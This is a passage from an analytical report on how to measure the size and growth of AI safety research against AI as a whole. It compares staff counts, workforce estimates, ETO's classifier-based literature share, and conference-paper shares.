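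These amounts show the scale of the physical expansion behind AI, and they are far larger than private investment. However, they include assets unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and plans can change before the end of the year. Most importantly, data centres serve customers as well as researchers. In Gan's illustrative scenario, 45% of a frontier company's compute goes to customers, so treating all spending on chips as capabilities research would greatly overstate the research budget.

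Capital expenditure shouldn't be added to private investment, because the same dollar can appear in both. In September 2025 OpenAI signed a five-year contract to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, starting in 2027. If OpenAI pays Oracle with money from investors, and Oracle uses it to build data centres, the sum of the two series includes that money twice.

Computing capacity avoids the problem of changing prices. Stanford HAI reports that the combined power of the world's AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, reaching the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The number of people or papers could not plausibly grow that fast for long, so the ratio of safety researchers to chips will almost certainly fall, and that fall is by itself weak evidence of neglect. Computing capacity is a fairer denominator for the compute that companies give to safety research,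 although they rarely publish that figure.

### Models and software projects

Some claims about safety concern the number of systems that need checking. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, keeps a list of notable models, hand-picked for their technical advances, historical importance or citations. The list contains 29 models from 2015, 119 from 2023, 98 from 2024 and 95 from 2025. This is the only measure by which AI has been shrinking since 2023. But a new model may have many more users and abilities than an old one, so the 95 models from 2025 may need far more testing than the 119 from 2023 did.

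Counting AI projects on the software-sharing site GitHub gives a very different result, with about 4.3 million in 2024 and 5.6 million in 2025. Most of these projects use existing AI methods, so the count is a poor measure of research. It would be more useful for judging whether safety tools are spreading among ordinary software developers.

### One safety series, several results

The next table applies the growth rule for shares to a hypothetical safety field that grows by 30% between 2023 and 2024. A growth factor of 1.06 means an increase of 6%. The last column gives the most recent growth for each measure.

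| Measure of AI | Growth factor, 2023 to 2024 | Change in safety relative to AI | Latest yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 0.82 | up 58% | 0.97 (2025) |
| AI publications | 1.06 | up 22% | 1.06 (2024) |
| Conference attendance | 1.22 | up 7% | 1.18 (2025, same conferences) |
| Corporate investment | 1.26 | up 3% | 2.30 (2025) |
| GitHub AI projects | 1.40 | down 7% | 1.30 (2025) |
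| Private investment | 1.45 | down 10% | 2.28 (2025) |
| Generative AI publications | 2.6 | down 50% | 2.6 (2024) |
| Computing capacity | 3.3 (average since 2022) | down 61% | 3.3 (average since 2022) |
| arXiv submissions, all subjects | | | 1.41 (average, 2024 to 2026) |
| Capital expenditure, four companies | | | 1.8 (2026, planned) |

Relative to AI as a whole, safety either rises by more than half or falls by more than half depending on the measure chosen, though the safety field is the same in every row. Someone could therefore use a correct calculation to argue either that safety is thriving, by choosing publications, or that it is losing ground, by choosing private investment.

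A measure can be a share of AI only if its numerator and denominator have the same units. Dividing safety researchers by AI investment, for example, gives researchers per billion dollars, which is a ratio but not a percentage of AI. Changes in this ratio can be informative, but its level has no natural meaning.

The choice of years can matter as much as the choice of measure. If safety had grown by 30% every year from 2013, it would have reached almost 18 times its original size by 2024. AI publications grew only 2.5-fold over those years, so safety's share of them would have risen about sevenfold. Corporate investment grew 17-fold, so safety would have kept pace with it almost exactly. But a year later, at the end of 2025, safety would have been 42% behind corporate investment, despite still growing by 30% a year.

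### Matching the measure to the claim

A good denominator includes work and spending that could have gone to safety instead. A researcher who writes a safety paper could have written another AI paper, so safety papers should be compared with all AI papers. A donor who funds a safety group usually could not have put the same money into an acquisition by Microsoft, so such acquisitions are a poor comparison for safety donations.

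| Claim about safety | Suitable measure of AI | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| It is a growing part of published AI research | AI publications | One database and one edition for every year |
| It is a growing part of research on language models | Publications on language models or generative AI | Whether the category's definition has changed |
| More of the people in AI work on it | Estimates of the AI workforce | Whether both counts include the same kinds of job |
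| Interest in it is growing faster than interest in AI | Conference attendance | Online events and changes to the list of conferences |
| Its funding is keeping up with investors' money | Private AI investment | Averages over several years, and large single deals |
| It is keeping up with the physical expansion of AI | Computing capacity or capital expenditure | Whether the safety figure is also in compute or dollars |
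| It is keeping up with the number of leading systems | Notable models | How much more each new system can do |

No measure in this list suits the most common claim, that companies spend far more on capabilities research than on safety research. Testing that claim requires the companies' own research budgets or research compute, which outsiders can mostly only estimate. Private investment and capital expenditure are easy to find, and people often use them instead, but they don't measure research spending.

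For the other claims, an analyst should choose the measure before calculating the result, then repeat the calculation with the next most reasonable measure. If safety's share of both publications and the workforce rises, the finding is fairly secure. If one share rises and the other falls, the analyst should name the measure in the headline, as in "safety grew faster than AI publications but more slowly than private AI investment".

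## Counting safety researchers against the machine learning workforce

Stephen McAleese has made the most detailed public counts of people working on AI safety. In 2022 he estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) did technical research and about 100 did non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. In September 2025 he estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. By these estimates, the field grew from about 400 to 1,100 FTEs in three years, or about 40% a year.

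Counts of safety researchers and machine learning researchers are too imprecise to show whether safety's share of the workforce grew from 2022 to 2025, because the errors in both counts are larger than the change in the share. The evidence for a rise is stronger if the comparison starts in 2020.

### How McAleese made the list

McAleese looked for organisations with web searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool from Google, and then visited their websites. He used each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work to make what he calls an intuitive guess at its number of full-time equivalents (FTEs).

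One version of the result lists 645 FTEs at 70 technical organisations, including 620 at organisations still active in 2025, and 489 FTEs at 45 non-technical organisations. (The 70 technical entries add up to 649.) Another version lists 604 FTEs at active technical organisations and 500 at 49 non-technical organisations. The largest technical entries are Britain's AI Security Institute (50 FTEs), Anthropic and the hackathon organiser Apart Research (40 each), the AI-testing nonprofit METR (31), and Google DeepMind (30).

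McAleese also fitted curves to the data from 2010 to 2025, which show the number of technical organisations growing by 24% a year and technical FTEs by 21%. He gives about 30% a year for non-technical work, but that figure comes from a straight-line fit, which has no constant percentage growth rate.

### What the list misses and what it overcounts

Readers found many faults in the 2025 list. The most basic is that it counts people at organisations known for AI safety rather than people who do AI safety work. It leaves out a university researcher who splits the week evenly between alignment and ordinary language model research, and someone who works on safety full time in a department that doesn't use the term. McAleese agreed with this objection.

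The list may undercount the academic groups it includes. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, put its technical staff at about 18 full-time equivalents, compared with 10 on the list. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese counted only teams that work on safety full time, leaving out company staff who do so occasionally.

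Chinese groups are almost absent from the technical list. The only one is Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs.

Other entries are too large. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 FTEs and then 40, which McAleese confirmed was a mistake. The list also gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, which studies AI ethics and the humanities as well as safety. A researcher there guessed that only about a quarter of that work was relevant. McAleese's 2022 count gave the centre 4 FTEs, so the two counts show sixfold growth there, although its safety work may have grown very little.

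That case suggests a wider problem with the fivefold rise in non-technical work. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 non-technical FTEs in the 2025 list. If the 2022 total of 100 was right, those organisations roughly tripled their non-technical staff in three years. More likely, McAleese found more of these organisations, or counted more of their staff, in 2025.

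The technical counts also differ in scope. In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The 2025 list covers a broader range of risks and includes several AI security companies. But the 2022 count had a row of about 80 people for independent researchers, academics outside the named groups and trainees. The 2025 list has no such row, although some of those people probably appear under its other entries.

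### Present sizes projected into the past

The 21% growth rate has a separate flaw. McAleese didn't have staff numbers for earlier years, so he gave each organisation its 2025 size in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, therefore adds 30 FTEs to every year from 2010. A reader who had been in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI, compared with about 50 in McAleese's series. In reply, McAleese explained his method and agreed that the 2015 figure was too high.

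This method overcounts researchers in the early years and so understates growth. In 2022 he instead assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line to its present size, which gave growth of 28% a year since 2000. The fall from 28% to 21% between his two analyses therefore doesn't show that the field's growth slowed.

Applying both assumptions to the 2025 list shows how much they matter. The middle row uses McAleese's two separate counts.

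| How to estimate 2022 | Technical FTEs, 2022 | Technical FTEs, 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every organisation always had its 2025 size | 406 | 624 | 15% |
| Two separate counts | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Every organisation grew steadily from one person | about 160 | 624 | 57% |

The first row is too high for 2022, because organisations such as Anthropic grew after that year. The last is probably too low, since many groups start with several people and then stop growing. A list made in 2025 also easily misses organisations that closed earlier, and this one records only three closures among technical groups. Such omissions make the past look smaller and growth look faster in both rows, which counteracts the error in the first row but adds to the error in the last.

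The 21% growth rate can't support one reader's conclusion that capabilities research was growing faster, at 30–40% a year. The reader compared it with rapid hiring at AI companies and the doubling of machine learning papers every two years. The conclusion may be true, but the 21% comes from a method that understates growth, and it covers 15 years, while the hiring figures covered only about four.

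### Other counts of safety researchers

Earlier estimates are much rougher. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimated that there were about 30 technical safety researchers in 2017 and 100 in 2022, compared with more than 100,000 people working on capabilities. Vox reported about 50 in 2020. *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022), a yearly industry survey, estimated that 300 safety researchers worked at large AI labs, up from under 100 in the previous edition.

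The last figure is hard to reconcile with McAleese's. He found 300 technical FTEs in the whole field in 2022, and his 2025 list has only 90 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. Benaich and Hogarth must have used a looser definition or counted people who worked on safety part of the time. Their numbers also tripled in one year, which probably reflects a more thorough search as well as hiring.

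80,000 Hours took more care over its own estimate for 2022. It first gave 300 people working directly on reducing existential risk from AI, then raised the figure to 400 in December, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. It described the change as a better estimate, not as growth. The 400 combined three methods, which gave very different numbers of technical researchers:

- 196 from a public database of AI safety organisations
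- 267 from McAleese's list, with small changes
- 580 from an estimate that included the relevant part of academic computer science

The last number is more than double either of the others, which supports the complaint that lists of organisations miss academics.

More recent estimates vary with how many risks they cover. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at "probably around 1,000". 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* says McAleese's 1,100 may be an undercount and estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks of all kinds. Qureshi's *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* repeated the estimate of a few thousand in February 2026.

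| Year | Estimate | Who is counted | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 30 | Technical researchers | Todd |
| 2020 | 50 | Technical researchers | Vox |
| 2021 | Under 100 | Safety researchers at large labs | Benaich and Hogarth |
| 2022 | 100 | Technical researchers | Todd |
| 2022 | 300 | Safety researchers at large labs | Benaich and Hogarth |
| 2022 | 400 (300 technical) | FTEs in the whole field | McAleese |
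| 2022 | 400 (200 to 1,000) | FTEs working directly on existential risk from AI | 80,000 Hours |
| 2025 | 1,100 (600 technical) | FTEs in the whole field | McAleese |
| Recent, undated | About 1,000 | People working on alignment and control | 80,000 Hours |
| 2026 | A few thousand | People working on the most important AI challenges | Qureshi |

The rows in this table count different groups, so they don't show a trend. Even for 2022 alone, estimates of the number of technical researchers range from 100 to 580.

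The 2026 figure has no accompanying list of organisations to check. AI safety fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice McAleese's total for the entire field a year earlier, which does suggest that people are entering the field quickly. Some people attend more than one fellowship, though, and many graduates won't find a job in safety. MATS, one of the most selective programmes, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in the field, but weaker programmes probably place a smaller share.

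### The machine learning workforce

Estimates of the workforce range from tens of thousands of people to tens of millions, depending on who qualifies.

The narrowest useful group is people with papers at NeurIPS. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) counts 25,677 authors on the 5,823 papers accepted in 2025. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) lists 2,674 NeurIPS papers for 2022. If the average number of authors per paper was the same in both years, there were about 11,800 authors in 2022, and the group grew 2.2-fold in three years.

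Research on a much larger set of authors supports that assumption. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) identified distinct authors in arXiv computer science papers and found that growth in their number accounted for 98.9% of the growth in papers between 2022 and 2025. Papers per author, with credit split among co-authors, therefore hardly changed. However, the two NeurIPS paper counts come from different sources and may not cover the same tracks of the conference.

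The number of active arXiv authors is a second, wider measure of the machine learning workforce. The groups in the study add up to about 155,600 active authors in 2021 and 308,600 in 2025, an increase of 18.7% a year. If growth was steady between those years, there were about 184,700 in 2022.

This total covers all of computer science, including databases and programming languages. Li and colleagues found that from 2010–2012 to 2023–2025, the number of people writing AI papers grew about 9.5% a year faster than the total for computer science. If that difference also held after 2021, the number of AI authors grew by about 30% a year, almost exactly the rate for NeurIPS.

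Counting authors overstates the full-time research workforce. About two-thirds of the 2025 authors first appeared on arXiv as computer science authors after 2021, and on average each was responsible for only a third of a paper that year. More than half of the 2021 authors posted no computer science paper in 2025. Many authors are students or people from other fields who contribute to one project and leave. Counting authors may also overstate growth, because roughly three-quarters of newcomers between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, so some of the increase comes from experienced researchers starting to use arXiv.

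Job data includes people who build AI systems but don't publish research. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a CSET brief, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States worked in AI development in March 2026. They used software to find job advertisements for roles that contribute directly to designing, training or deploying AI systems. For each occupation, they then multiplied the share of advertisements that were for such roles by the number of people employed. For example, 52% of advertisements for data scientists were for AI development, so this method would count about half of all data scientists as AI developers.

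The method assumes that people already in an occupation do the same mix of work as new recruits. Nobody has tested this directly for AI jobs. If employers advertise mainly for new AI roles while existing staff do older kinds of work, the estimate is too high. The method is still far more selective than CSET's previous definition, which classified whole occupations as AI work and would give a total of nearly 28 million people.

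Napper and Magrini (2025), in *Who is Building the Generative AI We Use?*, applied an even stricter definition to the same company's labour data. They counted nearly 40,000 specialised AI engineers in the United States, about a thirteenth of the CSET figure.

Counts based on online profiles can also be badly wrong when few of the people searched are researchers. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for people with strong machine learning research skills among 3.27 million employees of 403 IT consultancies. Their best method correctly recognised 79% of qualified people in a test set and wrongly accepted 7.4% of the others. Across all the consultancy employees, that error rate would produce about 240,000 false matches, so the team adjusted for how rare such people are at consultancies and estimated 1,121, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165.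 With the same adjustment, the method found only 9 machine learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees.

### Safety's share of the workforce

Most authors at machine learning conferences do technical research, so the fairest numerator is technical safety FTEs. Including policy staff would add people to the safety count who have no counterpart among the authors. The next table uses McAleese's separate counts of technical FTEs, which are 300 and 600.

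| Measure of the workforce | Size in 2022 | Size in 2025 | Safety share, 2022 | Safety share, 2025 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS authors | about 11,800 | 25,677 | 2.5% | 2.3% | down 8% |
| arXiv computer science authors | about 184,700 | 308,600 | 0.16% | 0.19% | up 20% |
| US AI developers | no estimate | 519,000 (March 2026) | | 0.12% | |

These are ratios rather than exact shares, because some safety researchers never publish at NeurIPS, and the safety figures are in full-time equivalents while the author figures count each author once. The third row also compares safety researchers worldwide with developers in one country, so the true worldwide proportion is lower.

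Estimates of safety researchers' share of the machine learning workforce range from 0.12% to 3.9%, a factor of about 30. Dividing the 600 technical safety FTEs by the number of US AI developers gives the lower estimate, and dividing 80,000 Hours' figure of about 1,000 by the number of NeurIPS authors gives the higher one.

It is also unclear whether safety researchers' share is rising or falling. The share falls when measured against NeurIPS authors and rises when measured against the arXiv group, and the result depends even more on what is assumed about past staff numbers.

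| Growth in technical safety FTEs, 2022 to 2025 | Share of NeurIPS authors | Share of arXiv authors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (always at 2025 size) | down 29% | down 8% |
| 2-fold (separate counts) | down 8% | up 20% |
| 3.9-fold (steady growth) | up 78% | up 132% |

Errors that affect both years equally don't change the trend in technical safety's share. If McAleese missed half of all technical researchers in both 2022 and 2025, correcting the counts would double the share in both years. But if he missed a different fraction in each year, even a small difference could reverse the trend. Technical safety had to grow 2.2-fold to keep its share of NeurIPS authors, so with 600 FTEs in 2025, its share fell only if there were more than about 275 in 2022. McAleese's estimate for 2022 is 300, only 25 above that threshold.

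The rise in safety researchers relative to arXiv authors is less sensitive to an undercount in 2022, but it would still disappear if there had been about 360 technical FTEs that year. The estimate that included academics was well above that, at 580.

The missing Chinese groups could also reverse the result. The Carnegie Endowment found that 41% of NeurIPS researchers worked in China in 2025, up from 27% in 2022. The denominator includes these researchers, but McAleese counted hardly any of China's safety researchers. Leaving China out of both sides gives about 8,600 NeurIPS authors in 2022 and 15,100 in 2025, and safety's share rises from 3.5% to 3.9% instead of falling. This correction is rough because the 2022 percentage comes from a smaller sample.

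Including non-technical staff would make safety's relative growth look much stronger, because total safety FTEs grew 2.75-fold, faster than either group of authors. But much of that growth comes from the non-technical count, where coverage changed most, and the denominators include few comparable jobs.

Job data can't show whether technical safety grew faster than the AI workforce either, because Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita estimated employment only for 2026. If the US had fewer than about 260,000 AI developers in 2022, their number doubled by early 2026 and technical safety grew more slowly. If it had more, technical safety grew faster. A better test would use one database to count how many different people published safety papers and how many published AI papers of any kind in the same years. That would include academics and Chinese groups, but not company staff who don't publish.

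The comparison is clearer from 2020. NeurIPS papers grew about 3.1-fold, from 1,903 in 2020 to 5,823 in 2025. Even if every organisation in McAleese's list had already reached its 2025 size in 2020, the list would have had 154 technical FTEs that year and grown 4.1-fold to 624. Safety's share would then have risen by about a third. With Vox's figure of 50 for 2020, the share would have roughly quadrupled.

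The lower figure is sensitive to the starting year. Anthropic began in 2021, and the same assumption means counting all 40 of its safety researchers from that year. Measured from 2021, the gain relative to NeurIPS papers becomes a 5% loss. Anthropic can't have had its 2025 safety staff in its first year, so the true change since 2021 was probably better than a 5% loss.

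## Measuring safety's share of the whole AI literature

Counting safety articles and AI articles in one database avoids the mismatch between staff lists and author counts. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project within CSET, maintains such a database and is the source of the often-quoted claim that only 2% of AI research is about safety. That figure is a rounded average over six years, and ETO's growth rates imply that safety's share of each year's articles nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022.

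### How ETO finds safety articles

ETO defines AI safety research as work focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world use with few harmful side effects. This includes research on robustness, explainability, bias, alignment with human values, and the testing and monitoring of deployed systems. It leaves out most research on privacy, research agendas and arguments about what fairness should mean. Policy research is also less likely to qualify. An article on how AI might eventually destabilise governments wouldn't count, because the effect is too indirect. ETO's category is therefore close to the broad sense of AI safety, but it probably misses some work on catastrophic risk, such as proposals for regulating the most advanced systems.

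ETO couldn't apply this definition by hand to more than a million articles, so it trained a classifier, which is software that sorts items into categories. ETO's *Documentation* for its Merged Academic Corpus describes the process:

1. ETO combines records from five sources, including arXiv and OpenAlex, into a collection of over 280 million scholarly articles and removes duplicates.
2. CSET's arXiv-trained software picks out the AI articles published since 2010 with an English title or abstract.
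3. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety or not.
4. ETO wrote 83 rules for guessing whether an article is about safety, most of them based on keywords. It applied the rules to the 2,806 articles and another 15,000 AI articles that nobody had labelled.
5. ETO trained the final classifier on those guesses and ran it on all the AI articles.

When ETO checked the classifier against staff judgements, about 73% of the articles the classifier flagged were about safety, and it found about 80% of all the safety articles. If these rates held everywhere, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel. Of 30,000 flagged articles, roughly 21,900 would be about safety. Those would be 80% of all safety articles, so the true total would be about 27,500.

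The rates may not hold across the whole literature, though. Safety articles are rare in AI research as a whole, but some of the articles that ETO's staff labelled came from safety-related conferences and workshops, where they are common. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 in 100 of the non-safety AI articles from 2017 to 2022, it would produce about 12,000 false positives, equal to 40% of ETO's safety total for those years. People also find the category hard to apply. When other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time.

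### Three editions of the count

ETO publishes its results in the Research Almanac, an online dashboard. Each edition covers six years. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, from April 2024, reported about 30,000 safety articles for 2017–2022 and put safety at "only 2%" of AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, from 2025, summarised the next edition, which found about 45,000 safety articles for 2018–2023 and again put the share at about 2%. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* introduced the latest edition, which covers 2019–2024.

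| Years | Safety articles | Growth in safety, first to last year | AI articles | Growth in AI, first to last year | Share according to ETO | Share calculated from the totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | about 1.2 million | 121% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | | | about 2% | probably 2.5% to 3.2% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | | about 1.8 million | | | about 3% |

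The AI figures in the first row come from ETO's *The state of global AI research*, a companion article. Dividing 30,000 by 1.2 million gives 2.5%. Both totals are rounded, so the exact share could be slightly below 2.5%, which would round to 2%.

The totals in the last row are calculated from the country figures. ETO attributes 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the world total, to the United States. Allowing for rounding, the world total is therefore between about 55,000 and 57,700. The same calculation for other countries narrows the range slightly. ETO's figures for all AI research imply between 1.80 and 1.88 million articles, so safety's share was between 2.9% and 3.2%.

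The "about 2%" for 2018–2023 is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The 45,000 safety articles would be less than 2.5% of the total only if ETO had found more than 1.8 million AI articles in those years. It found about that many for 2019–2024, a period that includes 2024 instead of 2018, when far fewer articles were published. The share for 2018–2023 was probably closer to 3% than to 2%.

Safety's share of citations was higher than its share of articles. In the first edition, the average safety article had 33 citations and the average AI article had 16, so safety received about 5% of all citations to AI research.

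### From a pooled share to yearly shares

ETO's growth rates show how safety's share of AI articles changed over time, which its pooled share does not. Between 2017 and 2022, the yearly number of safety articles grew by 315% (to 4.15 times its 2017 level), while the yearly number of AI articles grew by 121% (to 2.21 times). Safety's yearly share therefore rose by 88% (4.15 / 2.21 = 1.88).

In the second edition, ETO attributes safety's steady share of about 2% to the growth of AI research as a whole. But safety research quadrupled, so AI research would have had to quadruple too for the share to hold steady, and in the first edition it only somewhat more than doubled. The first two editions also share five of their six years, so even a sharp rise in 2023 would have had little effect on the pooled figure.

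Estimating the share in each year takes more guesswork. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) gives about 1,800 safety articles for 2017, and 315% growth would bring that to about 7,500 in 2022. If the number of AI articles rose by the same amount each year, the total of 1.2 million implies about 125,000 in 2017 and 275,000 in 2022. The other rows of the next table use only ETO's totals and growth rates.

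| Method | Safety share, 2017 | Safety share, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| DailyAI's figure for 2017, with AI growing by the same number each year | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| ETO's totals, with both growing by the same number each year | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| ETO's totals, with both growing by the same percentage each year | 1.7% | 3.2% |

Safety's share in 2022 was above 2% under all three methods.

An analyst could replace these estimates with exact figures. ETO's *Documentation* for its Emerging Technology Overlay describes a free dataset that labels each work in OpenAlex as AI or not, and each AI work as safety or not. Counting both labels by year would give safety's share for each year, although the results would differ somewhat from the Almanac's because the Almanac also uses other sources. ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* offers yearly counts by country and marks incomplete years. Adding the country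 counts together would overstate the total, because an article with authors in three countries is counted three times.

### Growth in the United States, China and India

In the latest edition, safety articles grew by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India between 2019 and 2024. India's growth rate is so high mainly because it started with very few articles. Its six-year total of 2,327 implies about 50 or 60 in 2019 and between 730 and 1,000 in 2024. Over the same period, yearly output rose by about 1,000 articles in the United States and about 1,500 in China.

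AI research also grew much faster in China and India than in the United States. The next table combines ETO's safety figures with its AI figures for six countries. The yearly shares are based on the assumption that each count rose by a constant amount every year.

| Country | Growth in safety | Growth in AI | Pooled share, 2019–2024 | Estimated share, 2019 | Estimated share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
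| United States | 66% | 35% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| Germany | 139% | 43% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 48% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Japan | 130% | 14% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| China | 365% | 119% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| India | 1,481% | 212% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Assuming steady percentage growth instead would raise India's share for 2024 to 2.0% and change the other countries' shares by 0.2 percentage points or less. Safety's share rose in all six countries and more than doubled in China. The United States still had the highest share in 2024, but the smallest proportional increase.

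The world share rose more slowly than these national figures might suggest, because AI research grew fastest in the countries where safety's share is lowest. If the United States, China and India had each kept their 2019 share, safety's share of their combined articles would have fallen from about 1.9% to 1.5%. It rose to about 2.5% instead. (This calculation counts an article twice if it has authors in two of the countries.)

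### Errors that could change the trend

A constant rate of false positives would hide part of the rise in safety's share, because false positives would grow only as fast as AI research as a whole. The rules ETO used to train the classifier could instead exaggerate the rise, because they included publication year among the clues to whether an article was about safety. If the rules favoured recent articles, the classifier may have learned to associate the vocabulary of recent AI research with safety. Checking a random sample of flagged articles from each year by hand would show how serious this problem is.

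The Almanac also leaves out research published only in Chinese because, according to ETO, Chinese policies have made the data hard to obtain. The omission probably makes safety's world share look too high, because safety is a small part of the Chinese research that ETO covers. If the database lacked 500,000 Chinese-language AI articles from 2019–2024, and 1.5% of them were about safety, as in China's English-language work, including them would lower the world share from about 3.0% to 2.7%. Nobody outside China has a good count of the missing articles, so the correction could be larger or smaller.

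ETO warns that its data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete. Missing articles lower the measured growth rates for both safety and AI, but they distort safety's share only if the database adds one kind of article sooner than the other. That could happen if safety researchers rely more on preprints than other AI researchers do, since preprints usually reach databases before journal articles. Safety's share in the latest year would then look too high at first.

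Late records also make it risky to subtract one edition from another. The first edition has 28,200 articles for 2018–2022 once 2017's 1,800 are removed. Subtracting those from the second edition's 45,000 leaves almost 17,000 for 2023, more than double the number for 2022. ETO did find an especially big jump in 2023, but it also keeps adding articles to earlier years, which probably explains part of the difference.

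Comparisons of countries across editions are even less reliable. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a revision that corrected many authors' affiliations and removed a commercial database, Web of Science, which cut about 7% of publications. ETO found that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields, but the corrected affiliations lowered some countries' counts. American authors contributed to 30% of the 45,000 safety articles in the second edition, or about 13,500, and to 11,829 in the latest. The latest edition shows American safety research growing by 66%, but a comparison of the two counts would suggest that it had shrunk.

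In ETO's latest edition, safety made up about 9% of IBM's AI articles, 8% of Amazon's and 7% of Microsoft's and Meta's, compared with 3% worldwide. ETO can't count research that companies keep private, which may inflate these shares, but the companies may also put more of their effort into safety than universities do.

### How the press reported the 2%

Semafor, which had exclusive early access to the first results, explained that ETO's definition covered more than existential risks and that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. It reported that safety papers had more than quadrupled but gave no growth rate for AI as a whole, which ETO published only in a later companion article. Without that rate, readers could not tell that safety's share was rising.

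DailyAI gave the figure as 2% in its headline and "less than 2%" in its summary, but ETO's totals put the share above 2%. The article then discussed the danger of an AI system that improves itself and escapes human control, which could give the impression that 2% of AI research addresses that danger. Most of the prominent topics that ETO found among the safety articles concerned other problems, such as algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a system's training data. A count limited to catastrophic risks would give a much smaller share.

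## Measuring safety's share of the main machine learning conferences

The Emerging Technology Observatory had to identify which of millions of articles were about AI before it could look for safety research. Conferences make this easier because each one publishes a complete list of its accepted papers. Four recent studies used those lists, and their estimates of safety's share of papers in 2025 range from 6% to 12%. Their results differ even more on the trend. Two narrow counts show a steep rise from less than 1%, while the broad counts show a moderate rise or almost none.

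*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. One of the five didn't take place in 2014, which slightly exaggerates the growth, but a topic still needed almost ten times as many papers in 2024 to keep its share.

According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the number of papers with ethics-related words in their titles more than doubled between 2015 and 2020. At the growth rate above, the total number of papers would have roughly tripled in five years, so a topic whose paper count only doubled would have made up a smaller share of the total.

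### Four counts

The longest narrow series comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which presents an online tracker built in 2026. The tracker's developers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. Each paper went into one of four classes: safety of frontier systems; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model then sorted the safety papers into 17 topics.

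Silva used almost the same four classes and newer DeepSeek models, but covered more conferences. The other two studies began with keywords.

| Study | Conferences | What counts | How the study found papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | AAAI, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, and the ethics conferences AIES and FAccT | Responsible AI | Keywords, then checks by people or a language model |
| The tracker | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | Narrow safety | A language model read every title and abstract |
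| Silva | AAAI, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, three conferences on language processing and three on ethics | Narrow safety, with ethics counted separately | A language model screened every title and abstract, then a second pass removed weak cases |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the ACL family of language-processing conferences | Broad safety, mainly harms from generative AI | Keywords in titles and abstracts |

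The next table gives the yearly results, with the number of papers in brackets.

| Year | Responsible AI at six conferences | Narrow safety, tracker | Narrow safety, Silva | Broad safety, Chalkidis and Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | (329) | 0.3% (9) | | |
| 2020 | 9.0% (489) | 0.7% (26) | 0.5% (34) | |
| 2021 | 10.3% (644) | 0.7% (31) | | |
| 2022 | 10.5% (696) | 1.0% (48) | | about 9% (600) |
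| 2023 | 11.6% (992) | 1.5% (101) | 1.5% (160) | |
| 2024 | 10.9% (1,278) | 4.2% (370) | 4.0% (580) | |
| 2025 | 9.5% (1,521) | 6.1% (744) | 6.4% (1,282) | about 12% (over 2,000) |
| 2026 | | 8.3% (999) | | |

The percentages for responsible AI are Stanford HAI's counts divided by Silva's totals for the same six conferences. They are above the 8% that Stanford HAI gives for the general conferences because they include AIES and FAccT, which specialise in the subject. Responsible AI made up 55% of AIES papers and 67% of FAccT papers in 2025. As a check, multiplying Silva's total for each conference by Stanford HAI's 2025 percentage gives 1,482 papers overall, within 3% of the published 1,521.

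Stanford HAI describes the share at the general conferences as flat since 2019. The calculated series also ends close to where it began, but it rises until 2023 and then falls. About three-quarters of the fall in 2025 comes from AAAI, where responsible AI dropped from around 13% of papers to 8%.

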